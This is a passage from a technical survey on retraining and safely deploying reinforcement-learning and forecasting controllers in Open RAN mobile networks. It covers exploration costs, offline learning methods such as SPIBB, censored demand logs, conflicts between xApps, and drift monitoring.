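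Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues (2026), in *ADORN*, let a reinforcement-learning agent make the decision for an Open RAN forecaster. At each step the agent observes the mean and variance of recent traffic, rounded so that there are only eight possible states. It then chooses to retrain or wait. Its reward depends on whether the forecaster's average error, as a share of average traffic, exceeds 25%. If Δ is the distance from that threshold, the rewards are:

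| Forecast error | Retrain | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25% | 300Δ + 50 | −500Δ − 50 |
| 25% or below | −200Δ − 50 | 100Δ + 20 |

When the error is 30%, the agent earns 65 points for retraining and loses 75 for waiting. When the error is 17%, it loses 66 points for retraining and earns 28 for waiting. If the same traffic state can have either error, an agent that considers only the immediate reward should retrain when the higher error is more than about 40% likely. The researchers chose these point values, so an operator would have to replace them with its own.

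To limit forgetting, the system uses eight forecasters, one for each traffic state, so retraining the one for heavy traffic leaves the one for light traffic unchanged. The researchers report that all eight reached a low error in training, but did not compare them with a single model on old traffic after an update, so the benefit is untested. New kinds of traffic would also have to go to a forecaster trained on a different kind of traffic.

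The team tested the agent on traffic from the emulated network that Polese and colleagues built, with eight decisions in each episode. Retraining at every step gave an error of 15% to 16%. Deciding at random retrained about four times per episode and gave an error of 18% to 19%. After 300 episodes, the agent retrained one to three times per episode and had an error of 17% to 18%.

The agent therefore avoided most of the retraining but lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Random decisions also kept the average error well below 25%, and the team did not test a forecaster that never retrained, so this traffic may have needed little retraining. The researchers also shuffled the traffic segments in every episode, which removed any lasting or steadily growing drift. The timing of retraining matters most under that kind of drift.

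A simple rule that retrains whenever the forecast error exceeds 25%, and waits otherwise, might do just as well. The system could follow this rule because it calculates the error before it acts. Under the researchers' scoring, the rule would earn a positive reward at every step, but they did not include it in the comparison.

The reward also assumes that retraining works. It is calculated from the error before retraining, so the agent receives the same reward whether the new model is better or worse. With a KPI as erratic as Liu and colleagues' voice-gap ratio, the agent could be rewarded for replacing a poor model with a worse one.

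## The cost of learning by trial on a live network

An operator needs recent traffic records to retrain a forecaster, and these accumulate whatever the operator does. A policy also has to learn how the network responds to different actions, and records of those responses exist only for actions that a person or system has already taken. Each trial on a live network determines the resources that some users receive.

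### Why a policy has to explore

Suppose the policy in the example cell gives 11 blocks to low-delay traffic. The reward shows how well 11 blocks worked, but not whether 8 would have kept the queue just as short and left 3 more for broadband. The policy can learn this only by trying 8. Engineers call this exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them.

A simple way to explore is to take a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action that currently looks best. Other algorithms sample every action from the policy's own probabilities, or add random noise to a numerical setting.

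In the example cell, broadband needs at least 32 of the 50 blocks to carry the 8 Mbit/s of traffic from the earlier forecasting example. Only 190 of the 1,326 possible splits provide that many, so a random split leaves broadband short 86% of the time. With ε at 0.1 and a decision every half-second, this happens about 620 times an hour. If one of these splits gives broadband 16 blocks, a backlog of 2 Mbit builds up in half a second, and the usual 36 blocks need another two seconds to clear it.

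Training usually involves less exploration as the policy improves, but it can still take a long time. Nagib, Abou-zeid and Hassanein (2022), in *Toward Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, simulated a base station with only 15 possible splits and found that a policy could need more than 17,000 steps to settle. Each step lasted 20 milliseconds, so this took less than six minutes of simulated time. The same number of steps would take 2.4 hours with a decision every half-second, and 177 days with one every 15 minutes. Nagib and colleagues add that a policy has to explore again whenever conditions change significantly.

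The computing time for training is also a problem for the fastest decisions. In *From Simulation to Reality*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.5 milliseconds for a link-adaptation decision and over 5 milliseconds for a training step. A base station that alternated between the two would miss several slots during each training step. Their design trains a separate copy of the neural network and regularly sends its parameters to the copy that makes decisions. In tests based on software radios and recorded indoor signals, the design delivered 70% more data than the conventional rule when the phone was moving, and slightly more when the phone was still. Training a separate copy removes the computing delay, but users still get worse service when a trial goes badly.

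### Where the trials take place

Engineers can obtain the experience a policy needs in three ways, and often combine them.

| Method | Where the trials take place | Risk to users during training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Live network | Poor service whenever a trial goes badly | Slow, because each cell can try only one action at a time |
| Offline learning | Past operation, recorded in logs | No new risk | Little or no evidence about actions that are rare in the logs |
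| Simulation, then transfer | Simulator | None until the policy goes live | The simulator differs from the network |

The O-RAN specifications require offline training before deployment, so the practical question is whether to continue training online afterwards.

### ColO-RAN: new traffic, then a new testbed

Polese and colleagues tested this in 2021. They trained a slicing policy offline on the traffic described earlier, with 4 Mbit/s for each broadband user and far less for the others. They then loaded it onto one base station in Colosseum, a large radio-network emulator, and let it continue learning by trial while every user received 1.5 Mbit/s.

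To follow the training, the team tracked a quantity that depends on the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

With four actions, entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Low entropy suggests that the policy has settled on particular actions.

Offline training ended at step 17,460. When the traffic changed, entropy rose and the policy began to favour different actions. It settled again at step 29,820, after 12,360 online steps. Online learning needed about 30% fewer steps than offline training but took longer in real time, because it could explore only one network configuration at a time, while offline training could explore 45 in parallel.

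The team also continued the training on Arena, an indoor testbed with one base station and three smartphones. This time entropy stayed stable. The average reward halved, which the team attributes to having three users instead of six. Polese and colleagues conclude that the policy coped better with new radio conditions than with new traffic, but they tested only one change of each kind, so the evidence that this holds generally is limited.

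Exploration temporarily reduced broadband throughput. Partway through online training, when the policy was trying random actions, throughput was lower than at the start, when the policy still used the actions it had learned for the old traffic. Throughput also varied more for the two broadband users. The team plots the fall but gives no figure for it. Throughput then recovered and was highest after training, when the policy no longer explored.

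With the new traffic, the retrained policy's cell throughput was 2 Mbit/s higher than an offline policy's at the 80th percentile. That is a large gain for a cell whose six users requested 9 Mbit/s in total. With the old traffic, the two performed about equally, so retraining had caused no noticeable loss of what the policy learned offline. However, online training had started from a different offline policy. The retrained policy and the one it was compared with had different sets of actions to choose from, which may account for part of the gain.

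Neither network had paying customers. Polese and colleagues warn that an operator may be unable to train this way on a commercial network, because the policy's exploration could degrade service.

### SafeSlicing: the gap between simulator and network

Training in a simulator keeps bad trials away from users, but the policy also learns from the simulator's errors. Liu, Choi and Han (2021) measured this effect in *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* while developing their SafeSlicing system. Their policy divided radio blocks, link bandwidth and server capacity among three slices. Each slice sent video frames to a server for object recognition. The paper's "real network" was a testbed with one base station and three phones.

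The team built the simulator from measurements of the same testbed. They recorded the delay for many allocations and used a statistical model to estimate the delay for allocations in between. Even so, the same policy performed differently in the simulator and on the testbed.

| | Simulator | Testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Range of delays | 0.70 to 0.76 s | 0.69 to 0.83 s |
| Share below 0.73 s | About 90% | 62% |

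With an SLA limit of 0.73 seconds, the share of misses would have risen from about 10% to 38%. The gap could be larger for an operator whose simulator relies on general assumptions about its cells.

Further training on the testbed also led to failures. The team first used a reward with a fixed penalty for breaking the limits. With this reward, the three slices met a 0.6-second delay limit only 57%, 23% and 43% of the time during training, and the policy often allocated more than the 80% of capacity set aside for slices. A fixed penalty is hard to choose because a small one allows violations and a large one makes the policy less likely to try better allocations.

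SafeSlicing adjusts the penalty during training. For a delay limit of 0.6 seconds, the update to the penalty's weight λ is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average delay − 0.6))

With η at 0.1, an average delay of 0.7 seconds raises λ from its starting value of 0.01 to 0.02. The weight keeps rising until the policy meets the limit.

A second neural network converts each proposed allocation into one that uses no more than 80% of capacity. Without this network, proposals ranged from about 20% to 260% of capacity. Cutting every excessive proposal to 80% would also enforce the limit, but many different proposals would then become the same trial, so the policy would learn little from them.

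Online training lasted 100 simulated days, with a decision every 15 minutes. At that pace, the same training on an operator's network would take more than three months. After training, SafeSlicing had an average delay of 0.60 seconds and used 34.3% of resources, compared with 0.71 seconds and 47.1% for the fixed-penalty policy. SafeSlicing never exceeded the capacity limit, while the fixed-penalty policy exceeded it 12.4% of the time.

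The capacity limit applies to every trial, but the policy has to learn to meet the delay limit, so users can experience long delays while it learns. The delay limit also applies to an average, and a result of 0.60 seconds leaves no margin. Some systems, such as OnSlicing, also switch to a baseline controller during learning.

Starting with a policy from another cell does not remove the problem either. Nagib and colleagues transferred a policy between simulated base stations with different mixes of slices. A station that followed the transferred policy for its first 500 steps had a high reward at the start but significant drops later. The researchers attribute the drops to the transferred policy being too specific to its original station.

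### Learning from logs

Offline learning needs no new trials, but ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms often fail on logs. Many of them estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. They update this estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. If the logs contain no example of an action, nothing corrects its estimated value. Some of these estimates will be too high by chance, and the maximum selects them. An online policy would eventually try such an action, receive a poor reward and lower the estimate.

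*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) addresses this with a method called SPIBB, which copies the baseline policy wherever the logs contain too few examples. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) applies SPIBB to antenna tilt. At each step, the policy tilts an antenna up, tilts it down or leaves it alone, based on its current tilt and measurements of coverage, capacity and signal quality.

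The operator first runs the baseline and records each state, action, reward and next state. The algorithm then counts how often each action appears in each state. Actions with counts below a threshold, N∧, keep the probability the baseline gave them. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. The algorithm then updates its estimates and repeats until the policy stops changing.

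The table shows an invented example for one state, with a threshold of 30. The algorithm estimates that tilting down is better than keeping the current tilt.

| Action | Baseline's probability | Examples in the logs | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tilt | 70% | 140 | 0% |
| Tilt down | 20% | 40 | 90% |
| Tilt up | 10% | 20 | 10% |

If the baseline had always kept the same tilt in this state, the logs would contain no alternatives and the new policy could only copy the baseline. SPIBB therefore still relies on varied actions, but on ones already in the logs. Peri, Russo and colleagues (2024), an Ericsson-led team, reached a similar conclusion in *Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation*. They found that offline methods for link adaptation matched online ones if a suitable policy had collected the data.

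### Results for antenna tilt

Vannella and colleagues tested SPIBB on an unchanging simulated network with 21 cells and 2,000 users. The two baselines were a rule used in real networks and a learned policy whose training they had stopped early. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Average reward | Average in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.562 | −0.649 |
| Partly trained baseline | −0.327 | −0.448 |
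| SPIBB, from that baseline's logs | −0.278 | −0.399 |
| Rule-based baseline | −0.219 | −0.309 |
| SPIBB, from the rule's logs | −0.151 | −0.224 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 |

SPIBB closed 87% of the gap between the rule and the best policy. It also improved on each baseline in the worst runs, which matters more to an operator worried about failures. But the policy trained on the rule's logs was very sensitive to the threshold, especially in the worst cell. The researchers suggest this was because the rule's nearly fixed behaviour left too little variety in the training data.

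It is unclear how much the safeguard contributed to these results, which come from 100 records and a threshold of 100. With ordinary counts, almost every action would have been below the threshold, and SPIBB would have copied the baseline. The team instead used an approximate count for continuous measurements. The printed formula for this count adds up the distances between the current state and the recorded ones, so very different states would raise the count most. The method needs the opposite, so the formula may be a misprint. The paper also describes a final policy that chooses actions according to their estimated values, without copying the baseline's probabilities for rare actions.

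### What the SPIBB guarantee assumes

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is no more than ζ below the baseline's:

ζ = (4V ÷ (1 − γ)) × √((2 ÷ N∧) × ln(2 × |X| × |A| × 2^|X| ÷ δ)) − G

V is the largest possible total reward, |X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and G is the improvement predicted from the logs. A higher threshold makes the guarantee stronger but leaves the policy fewer actions to change.

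The proof assumes a finite number of states, a known baseline and a network that responds to actions exactly as it did when the operator collected the logs. It also covers only the expected total reward, so an individual cell or hour can still do worse than under the baseline.

The required counts can be very large. If each of the four tilt measurements has only three levels, there are 81 states. With three actions, γ at 0.9 and 95% confidence, N∧ must reach about 21 million before the first term falls to a tenth of V. Vannella and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 300, with continuous measurements and a neural network. The proof therefore does not cover their results, which are experimental evidence of improvement.

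Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from the logs and prove a similar guarantee. This could help an operator whose logs include manual changes by engineers. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the strict threshold with a limit on how far the policy may depart from the baseline. The limit tightens as uncertainty grows.

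Neither change protects against shifts in the network after the logs were taken. Suppose the logs contain 200 cases in which tilting an antenna down improved service, and then a new carrier opens next to it. Tilting down may now leave a gap in coverage or unused capacity, but the algorithm still counts 200 examples and treats the action as well understood. It therefore departs from the baseline based on outdated evidence, and more old data would only increase its confidence.

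The operator can discard the old logs after a known change. All counts then fall to zero, and SPIBB returns the baseline policy until enough new examples accumulate. This is cautious, but it gives up the improvement over the baseline each time and depends on someone noticing the change.

### Conservative and distributional learning

Other offline methods lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions without referring to a baseline. Eldeeb and Alves (2024), in *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Radio Resource Management*, use conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

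L = ½ × L_usual + α × average of [ln Σ e^Q(s, ã) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the recorded action, and the sum covers every possible action ã. Suppose two actions each have an estimated value of 5, and a third, which never appears in the logs, has an estimated value of 8. When the recorded action is one of the first two, the term in brackets is about 3.1. Lowering the third value to 4 reduces the term to about 0.9. Training therefore pushes down high values that the logs do not support.

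The researchers combine this with distributional learning, which estimates a range of possible total rewards instead of only the average. An action that always earns 10 has the same average as one that earns 12 nine times in ten and loses 8 the rest of the time. An operator with a strict SLA would prefer the first, but an algorithm that estimates only averages would rate them equally.

The test was a simulation in which four access points chose which of 24 users to serve. Ordinary algorithms failed to converge on the logs, while both conservative algorithms did better than the online policy. The combined method scored highest, but the paper gives its gain over online learning as 10% in the abstract and 20% in the results.

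This test still relied on exploration, because its logs came from the last fifth of an online policy's training, after the policy had tried many poor actions in the simulator. An operator whose logs come from a fixed rule would have much less varied data to learn from.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues at Ericsson used offline learning from logged data to adjust when phones switch between two cells, and improved on a fixed rule by up to 7%. The same logs could also train policies for different objectives, so changing the objective would not necessarily require new trials.

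### Do released models continue to learn?

Operators have tested several learned models on commercial traffic since 2025, but their public accounts do not describe exploration after release. Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale trials with T-Mobile in the United States of a neural network for link adaptation. It reported that the mobile network carried nearly 10% more data per unit of spectrum than with older rules and download rates rose by up to 15%. BT then deployed Ericsson's software across its EE network in London after a trial in September 2026. BT reported a 26% rise in average download throughput, according to Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network*.

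T-Mobile also reported a 16% rise in peak-hour download throughput from a model that directs antenna beams in New York. TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'* notes that T-Mobile did not disclose how many sites were involved. None of these accounts states whether the models kept learning, or how service in the worst cells changed.

Samsung and KDDI ran a trial for several months across hundreds of cells in and around Tokyo. Advanced Television's *Samsung, KDDI validate AI-powered RAN optimisation on live 5G SA* (2026) reports an average throughput gain of 31% at peak hours. The companies trained the model under live conditions, but it predicts suitable settings for each cell, and the article does not report that it learned by trying settings whose effects were uncertain.

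Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) comes closest to describing learning after release. Its system, built on Google's Gemini language model, finds upcoming public events, checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd, and can reallocate resources. It records its actions and their outcomes to improve later performance. The company does not say whether those records retrain a model or whether the system takes any actions simply to learn from them.

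## Models that change the conditions they and others learn from

A model can distort its own future training data even if it never experiments on users. Its allocations limit how much traffic the network carries, and the logs of that traffic become training data for its next version. Its actions also change the conditions that other controllers on the network learned from. Either effect can make a model fail even when user behavior hasn't changed.

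### Hidden demand

Network logs usually record the traffic that a slice carried, which can be less than its users wanted. Suppose users want 20 Mbit/s, but the slice can carry only 15. The logs record 15, and a forecaster retrained on them learns to predict a demand of 15. The unmet demand for the other 5 Mbit/s soon disappears, because video applications switch to lower quality and some users give up.

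The table shows this slice over two more rounds, with illustrative figures in Mbit/s. Each new forecast sets the capacity for the next period. In the last column, users want 20 half the time and 8 the other half, and the forecaster outputs the average because it cannot predict which level comes next.

| | Steady demand, no margin | Steady demand, margin of one eighth | Varying demand, margin of one eighth |
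|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1: capacity | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Period 1: average in logs | 15 | 15 | 11.5 |
| Period 2: capacity | 15 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Period 2: average in logs | 15 | 16.9 | 10.5 |
| Period 3: capacity | 15 | 19.0 | 11.8 |
| Period 3: average in logs | 15 | 19.0 | 9.9 |

Without a margin, the forecaster matches the logs perfectly while users get three-quarters of the capacity they want. More frequent retraining, which reduced errors for steady KPIs in the LEAF study, would repeat the mistake. The margin solves the problem when demand is steady, because capacity reaches 21.4 Mbit/s in the fourth period. When demand varies, capacity shrinks towards 10.3 Mbit/s even with the margin. This happens because the logs record demand in full at quiet times but cut it off at busy times, so each average is too low.

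A loss function that penalizes shortage more than waste doesn't correct this either. A forecaster that predicts the 90th percentile would hold the varying slice at 15 Mbit/s, but it could not go higher because no entry in the logs exceeds 15.

Switching off a cell to save energy is an extreme case, because the cell then logs no traffic. A forecaster retrained on those logs may predict no demand for the cell at that hour, even if users would have connected to it.

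### Finding out what users wanted

Queue length can reveal some of the missing demand. The data arriving for a slice equals the data delivered, plus the growth of the queue and any data the base station discards. In the first second of the shortage, the slice delivers 15 Mbit and its queue grows by 5 Mbit, which gives the true demand of 20 Mbit/s. Applications then slow down, and the total falls towards 15 Mbit/s. If the queue stays long while traffic stays at the slice's limit, it still shows that users want more, but it doesn't measure the size of the unmet demand.

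Rejected requests help measure unmet demand where the network admits users one at a time. If 20 people each request a 1 Mbit/s stream and the slice accepts 15, the five rejections account for the 5 Mbit/s of demand that was not served. But if each rejected phone tries three times, the log contains 30 requests, so the operator should count phones rather than attempts. Users can also request more or less than they need. *Flex* (2020), a paper on sharing computers in data centres, notes that users estimate the resources they request or even pick them at random.

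The operator could also raise the slice's capacity to 25 Mbit/s for a few evenings and see whether traffic rises. This is a form of exploration, and any harm would fall on the slices that give up blocks for it.

Statisticians call records like these censored. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) examines the same problem in shared transport, where people can only use the vehicles available. Researchers often delete the affected periods or replace them with the average of unaffected ones, but neither method works well when many records are censored. If a slice reaches its limit every weekday evening, deleting those evenings means the forecaster is never trained on a busy evening.

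The paper recommends a model that accounts for the censoring. One way to do this is to treat a record at the limit as "at least 15" instead of "exactly 15", and train the model to give that outcome a high probability. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 Mbit/s, a forecast centred on 15 gives "at least 15" a probability of 50% and one centred on 20 gives it 99%, so training raises the forecast. But a forecast centred on 25 scores almost the same as one centred on 20, so the model also needs some uncensored records to learn the right level. These studies support the mechanism, but they come from other industries and do not show how much demand goes unrecorded in mobile networks.

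### Three kinds of conflict

Operators can run several controllers, often from different vendors, on one RIC. The O-RAN Alliance's specifications distinguish three ways these controllers can conflict.

| Conflict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two controllers set the same parameter to different values | A slicing xApp and a load-balancing xApp both set the number of blocks for each slice |
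| Indirect | Two controllers set different parameters that affect the same part of the network's performance | One xApp assigns blocks and another sets transmit power, and both affect download throughput |
| Implicit | One controller disturbs another in a way that is not obvious from their settings | An energy saver closes the cell to which a load balancer sends users |

The examples of direct and indirect conflict come from *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025). *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes an implicit conflict between an energy saver and a load balancer that leaves transferred users with weak signals and more failed handovers. It also criticizes the official definitions for making the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand.

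*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) distinguishes indirect from implicit conflicts by what the operator knows. A conflict is indirect if the operator's records already link the changed parameter to the harmed KPI, and implicit if they do not. An implicit conflict can therefore become indirect once engineers understand it.

Controllers on different platforms can also conflict. According to *COMIX* (2025), an xApp can contradict a policy from an rApp, and xApps on separate RICs can conflict when they control neighbouring base stations. A conflict manager that checks only its own RIC's commands would miss those from the other RIC.

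### How retraining one controller can break another

Suppose a load balancer has learned to move phones from busy cell A to quieter cell B, and an energy saver closes B late at night, when A is rarely busy. The operator then retrains the energy saver but leaves the load balancer unchanged. The new energy saver closes B earlier, and it may pass its own tests, with better forecasts and lower energy use.

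Let a be the load balancer's action, b the energy saver's action, and π(b|s) the probability that the energy saver chooses b in state s. The response that the load balancer learns is an average over the energy saver's choices:

P(s′|s, a) = Σ π(b|s) × P(s′|s, a, b), summed over b

Retraining the energy saver changes π, which changes the left-hand side even if users and radio conditions stay the same. Suppose moving phones to B earns a reward of 10 when B is open and −30 when it is closed, and B used to be open 95% of the time when A was busy. The average reward was then 8. If the new energy saver leaves B open only 60% of the time when A is busy, the average falls to −6. The load balancer keeps moving phones to B because its parameters still reflect the old average.

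Retraining the load balancer could make the problem worse. The balancer would learn to avoid B, so B's logs would show less traffic. The next version of the energy saver might then close B even earlier and leave A to carry the load.

Lu and colleagues warn that independently developed xApps and rApps can make the network's behaviour unstable for one another in this way. The example is inferred from how policies learn, because none of the experiments below retrained one controller while another stayed fixed. The experiments measured conflicts between existing controllers in a simulator, on an emulator and on a testbed with three phones. How often such conflicts occur in live networks is unknown. More controllers create more possible conflicts, but *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* cautions that running several xApps together does not guarantee a conflict.

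### Profiling controllers before deployment

PACIFISTA, a framework first published in 2024, estimates how badly controllers will conflict before the operator runs them together. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) explains its method and extends it. The operator runs each controller alone in a test network and records how often each value of each setting and KPI occurs. PACIFISTA compares these profiles, gives each pair of controllers a severity score between 0 and 1, and selects a set of controllers whose conflicts are acceptable.

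The 2026 study emulated one base station on Colosseum, with 50 blocks and three users who requested 3.5 Mbit/s in total. One xApp removed blocks to save energy, and the other added blocks to raise throughput. Both followed simple rules and changed the allocation by three blocks at a time.

PACIFISTA's profiles do not show how service will change when both xApps run, so the team added a prediction. It assumes that the latest command always takes effect, and it therefore gives more weight to the xApp that sends commands more often. If τᵢ is the time between commands from xApp i, its weight is:

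wᵢ = (1 ÷ τᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ τⱼ)

If the energy saver acts every 2 seconds and the throughput xApp acts every 10, their separate profiles get weights of 83% and 17%. The predicted profile is the weighted average of the two.

The team tested three timing combinations. The table gives distances between cumulative distributions, where 0 means the distributions are identical. For the predictions, it shows the worst of the three results.

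| Measurement | Largest gap between the two xApps | Largest gap between prediction and joint run | Average gap between the two xApps | Average gap between prediction and joint run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Throughput | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Queue | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The two xApps almost never chose similar allocations, but light traffic and the radio conditions kept the effect on throughput and queues much smaller. The severity score, based on average gaps, was only 0.20. The same pair could do more harm in a busy cell, so a score is valid only for conditions like those in the test.

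The predictions were close on average, but for queues, the prediction differed from the joint run by more than the two xApps differed from each other. Some of that gap may be ordinary variation between runs, but it could also mean that running the xApps together produced queues that neither profile contained. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when controllers react strongly to one another. Learned policies are likely to react this way because their inputs include the results of other controllers' actions. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) has since applied PACIFISTA to reinforcement-learning xApps for slicing and scheduling.

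Retraining also makes a controller's profile outdated. PACIFISTA profiles a controller once, when the operator adds it to the catalogue, so a retrained version needs a new profile even if its name and purpose are the same.

Testing combinations of xApps directly would avoid some of these problems, but there are soon too many to test. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 17 xApps, which can form 136 pairs and 680 groups of three. The system uses a language model to choose xApps for each operator request. If a KPI then misses its target, the model diagnoses the conflict and the system tries again. It met the KPI targets in 28.6% more cases than earlier methods, though the benchmark had only ten cases, each run five times. Because diagnosis starts only after a KPI misses its target,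 users on a live network could experience the conflict first.

### Giving one controller priority

A conflict manager can also check commands as controllers issue them. In a design from the O-RAN SC, the community that develops open-source software for the RIC, an xApp requests guidance from the manager before it acts. The design covers direct conflicts, which the manager can recognize because two requests target the same setting.

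*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a priority rule over the air at Virginia Tech, with one base station and three phones. Two rule-based xApps divided the blocks between slices A and B every ten seconds. One always split them equally, while the other gave A more if it had more users. With one phone in each slice, both chose an equal split, so a test with only two phones would have shown no conflict. When a third phone joined A, one xApp called for giving A 58% of the blocks, while the other still called for an equal split.

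The standard deviation of throughput averaged 2.96 Mbit/s in ten runs without a manager and 0.65 Mbit/s in ten runs with the priority rule, a fall of 78%. Throughput was steadier in every run with the rule than in any run without it. Average throughput rose by 6%, but it varied so much between runs that the rise could be due to chance.

The steadier service is unsurprising, because the manager rejected every conflicting command from the equal-split xApp. This was much like switching that xApp off, and it meant the operator gave up its goal of equal shares. The test does show that unmanaged conflict can make service unstable on real phones. In one run, the slice B phone's throughput repeatedly more than doubled and then fell back. The conflicting commands alone would have changed that slice's share only between 42% and 50%, so something else probably amplified the effect.

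Wadud and colleagues compared fixed priority with a more selective method in a simulation of 13 base stations and 117 users. One xApp raised transmit power to improve coverage, and the other lowered it to save energy. Their manager predicts what the signal would be if both commands were applied and allows for an error of 3.36 dB, which covered about 95% of past errors. If the signal would stay above the operator's limit even if the prediction were too high by that amount, the manager permits both commands. If the signal would miss the limit even if the prediction were too low by that amount, the manager reduces or blocks the power cut. In uncertain cases, it holds back the cut for up to one second.

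| Method | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy (J) | Decisions with signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manager | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority for coverage | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Selective method | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Managing the conflict helped, but the signal was still below the limit in more than half of decisions. The paper also reports that the selective method intervened 30% less often than fixed priority. In the run that produced this figure, it reduced or blocked 280 of 400 power cuts and delayed another 101. If delays count as interventions, the difference is under 5%.

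These tests cover only direct conflicts. A priority rule triggered by two commands on the same setting would not detect an energy saver closing cell B while a load balancer sends phones there, because one command concerns the cell and the other concerns handovers. To find such conflicts, researchers have trained neural networks on graphs that connect controllers, settings and KPIs. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes one, GRAPHICA, that predicts all three kinds of conflict and identifies the xApps responsible.

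A manager can also test conflicting commands in a digital twin, a simulation that copies the state of the live network. *COMIX* does this for two reinforcement-learning xApps that control transmit power, one for data rate and the other for energy efficiency. The result depends on how closely the twin matches the network, and the same was true of the SafeSlicing simulator.

### Training controllers together

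Engineers can instead train several policies together, so that each learns how the network responds while the others are active. They can also use distillation to merge trained xApps into one model. This prevents separate xApps from issuing contradictory commands, but Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that distillation provides no way to check that the merged model behaves as intended.

Joint training requires access to every model, which competing vendors may refuse to give. It also prepares each policy only for the versions of the other policies it trained with. If one vendor later retrains its xApp alone, or the operator adds another xApp, the remaining policies encounter responses that were absent from their training.

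Cinemre (2025) uses a scheduler to choose which of several pre-trained xApps should be active in the current conditions, which avoids training them jointly. The study applies the scheduler to an indirect conflict between an xApp that controls power and one that controls resource blocks, and neither needs retraining. The scheduler still has to identify the conditions correctly, and an xApp cannot optimize its objective while it is switched off.

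## Detecting that a model has stopped working

An operator knows when it opens a carrier or retrains a controller, but it gets no notice when users' habits change or a measurement develops a fault. To detect such changes, the operator has to monitor its models while they run. It can track a model's inputs, its uncertainty estimates, its errors once the true outcomes are known, and the service KPIs.

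| Signal | What the operator needs | Earliest response | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A sample of the training data | When an unfamiliar input arrives | Changes in how inputs relate to outcomes |
| Stated uncertainty | A model that outputs probabilities or a range | With the model's next output | Confident mistakes |
| Errors | The true outcomes | When the outcomes arrive | Faults that distort forecasts and outcomes alike |
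| Service KPIs | Measurements of each slice's service | After service has worsened | Wasted capacity, and the cause of the trouble |

The further ahead a model forecasts, the longer it takes for errors to reveal a problem. Engineers can check an hourly forecast after an hour, but they had to wait 180 days to check the capacity forecasts that Liu and colleagues studied. The Covid lockdown still raised the measured error at once, because the forecasts being checked at the time had been made half a year earlier. But if a faulty measurement had spoiled the forecasts made that week, their errors would have appeared only 180 days later. A policy makes no forecasts, so its operator has to rely on the other three signals.

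*Mobile Traffic Classification through Physical Channel Fingerprinting* (2019) is an early example of monitoring a model's stated uncertainty. A neural network identifies the app or service that produced a stretch of mobile traffic and outputs a probability for each possibility. The system stores the typical probabilities for each app in the training data and flags new traffic whose probabilities differ too much from them. The threshold was set as strict as possible without flagging valid traffic in the test data. This method works only if unfamiliar traffic produces unusual probabilities. In the earlier softmax example, an extreme load raised the policy's confidence from 73% to 99.3%, so an alarm for low confidence would not have gone off.

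Service KPIs are the most direct signal, but they rarely identify the cause. *Machine Learning-Driven Anomaly Detection for 5G O-RAN Performance Metrics* (2025) describes an xApp that looks for phones with abnormal KPIs and low throughput. It could flag the effects of a failing resource manager, but a storm or a damaged antenna might trigger the same alarm. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) notes that dropped calls are easy to count at each base station, but that the count alone is seldom useful because engineers also need to know how large an area is affected and why.

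KPIs can also reveal a fault outside the model. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenTwin* that an open-source base station could acknowledge a control request as successful without changing its scheduler. The model's inputs and output could then look normal even though its decisions had no effect.

### KSWIN on a series of errors

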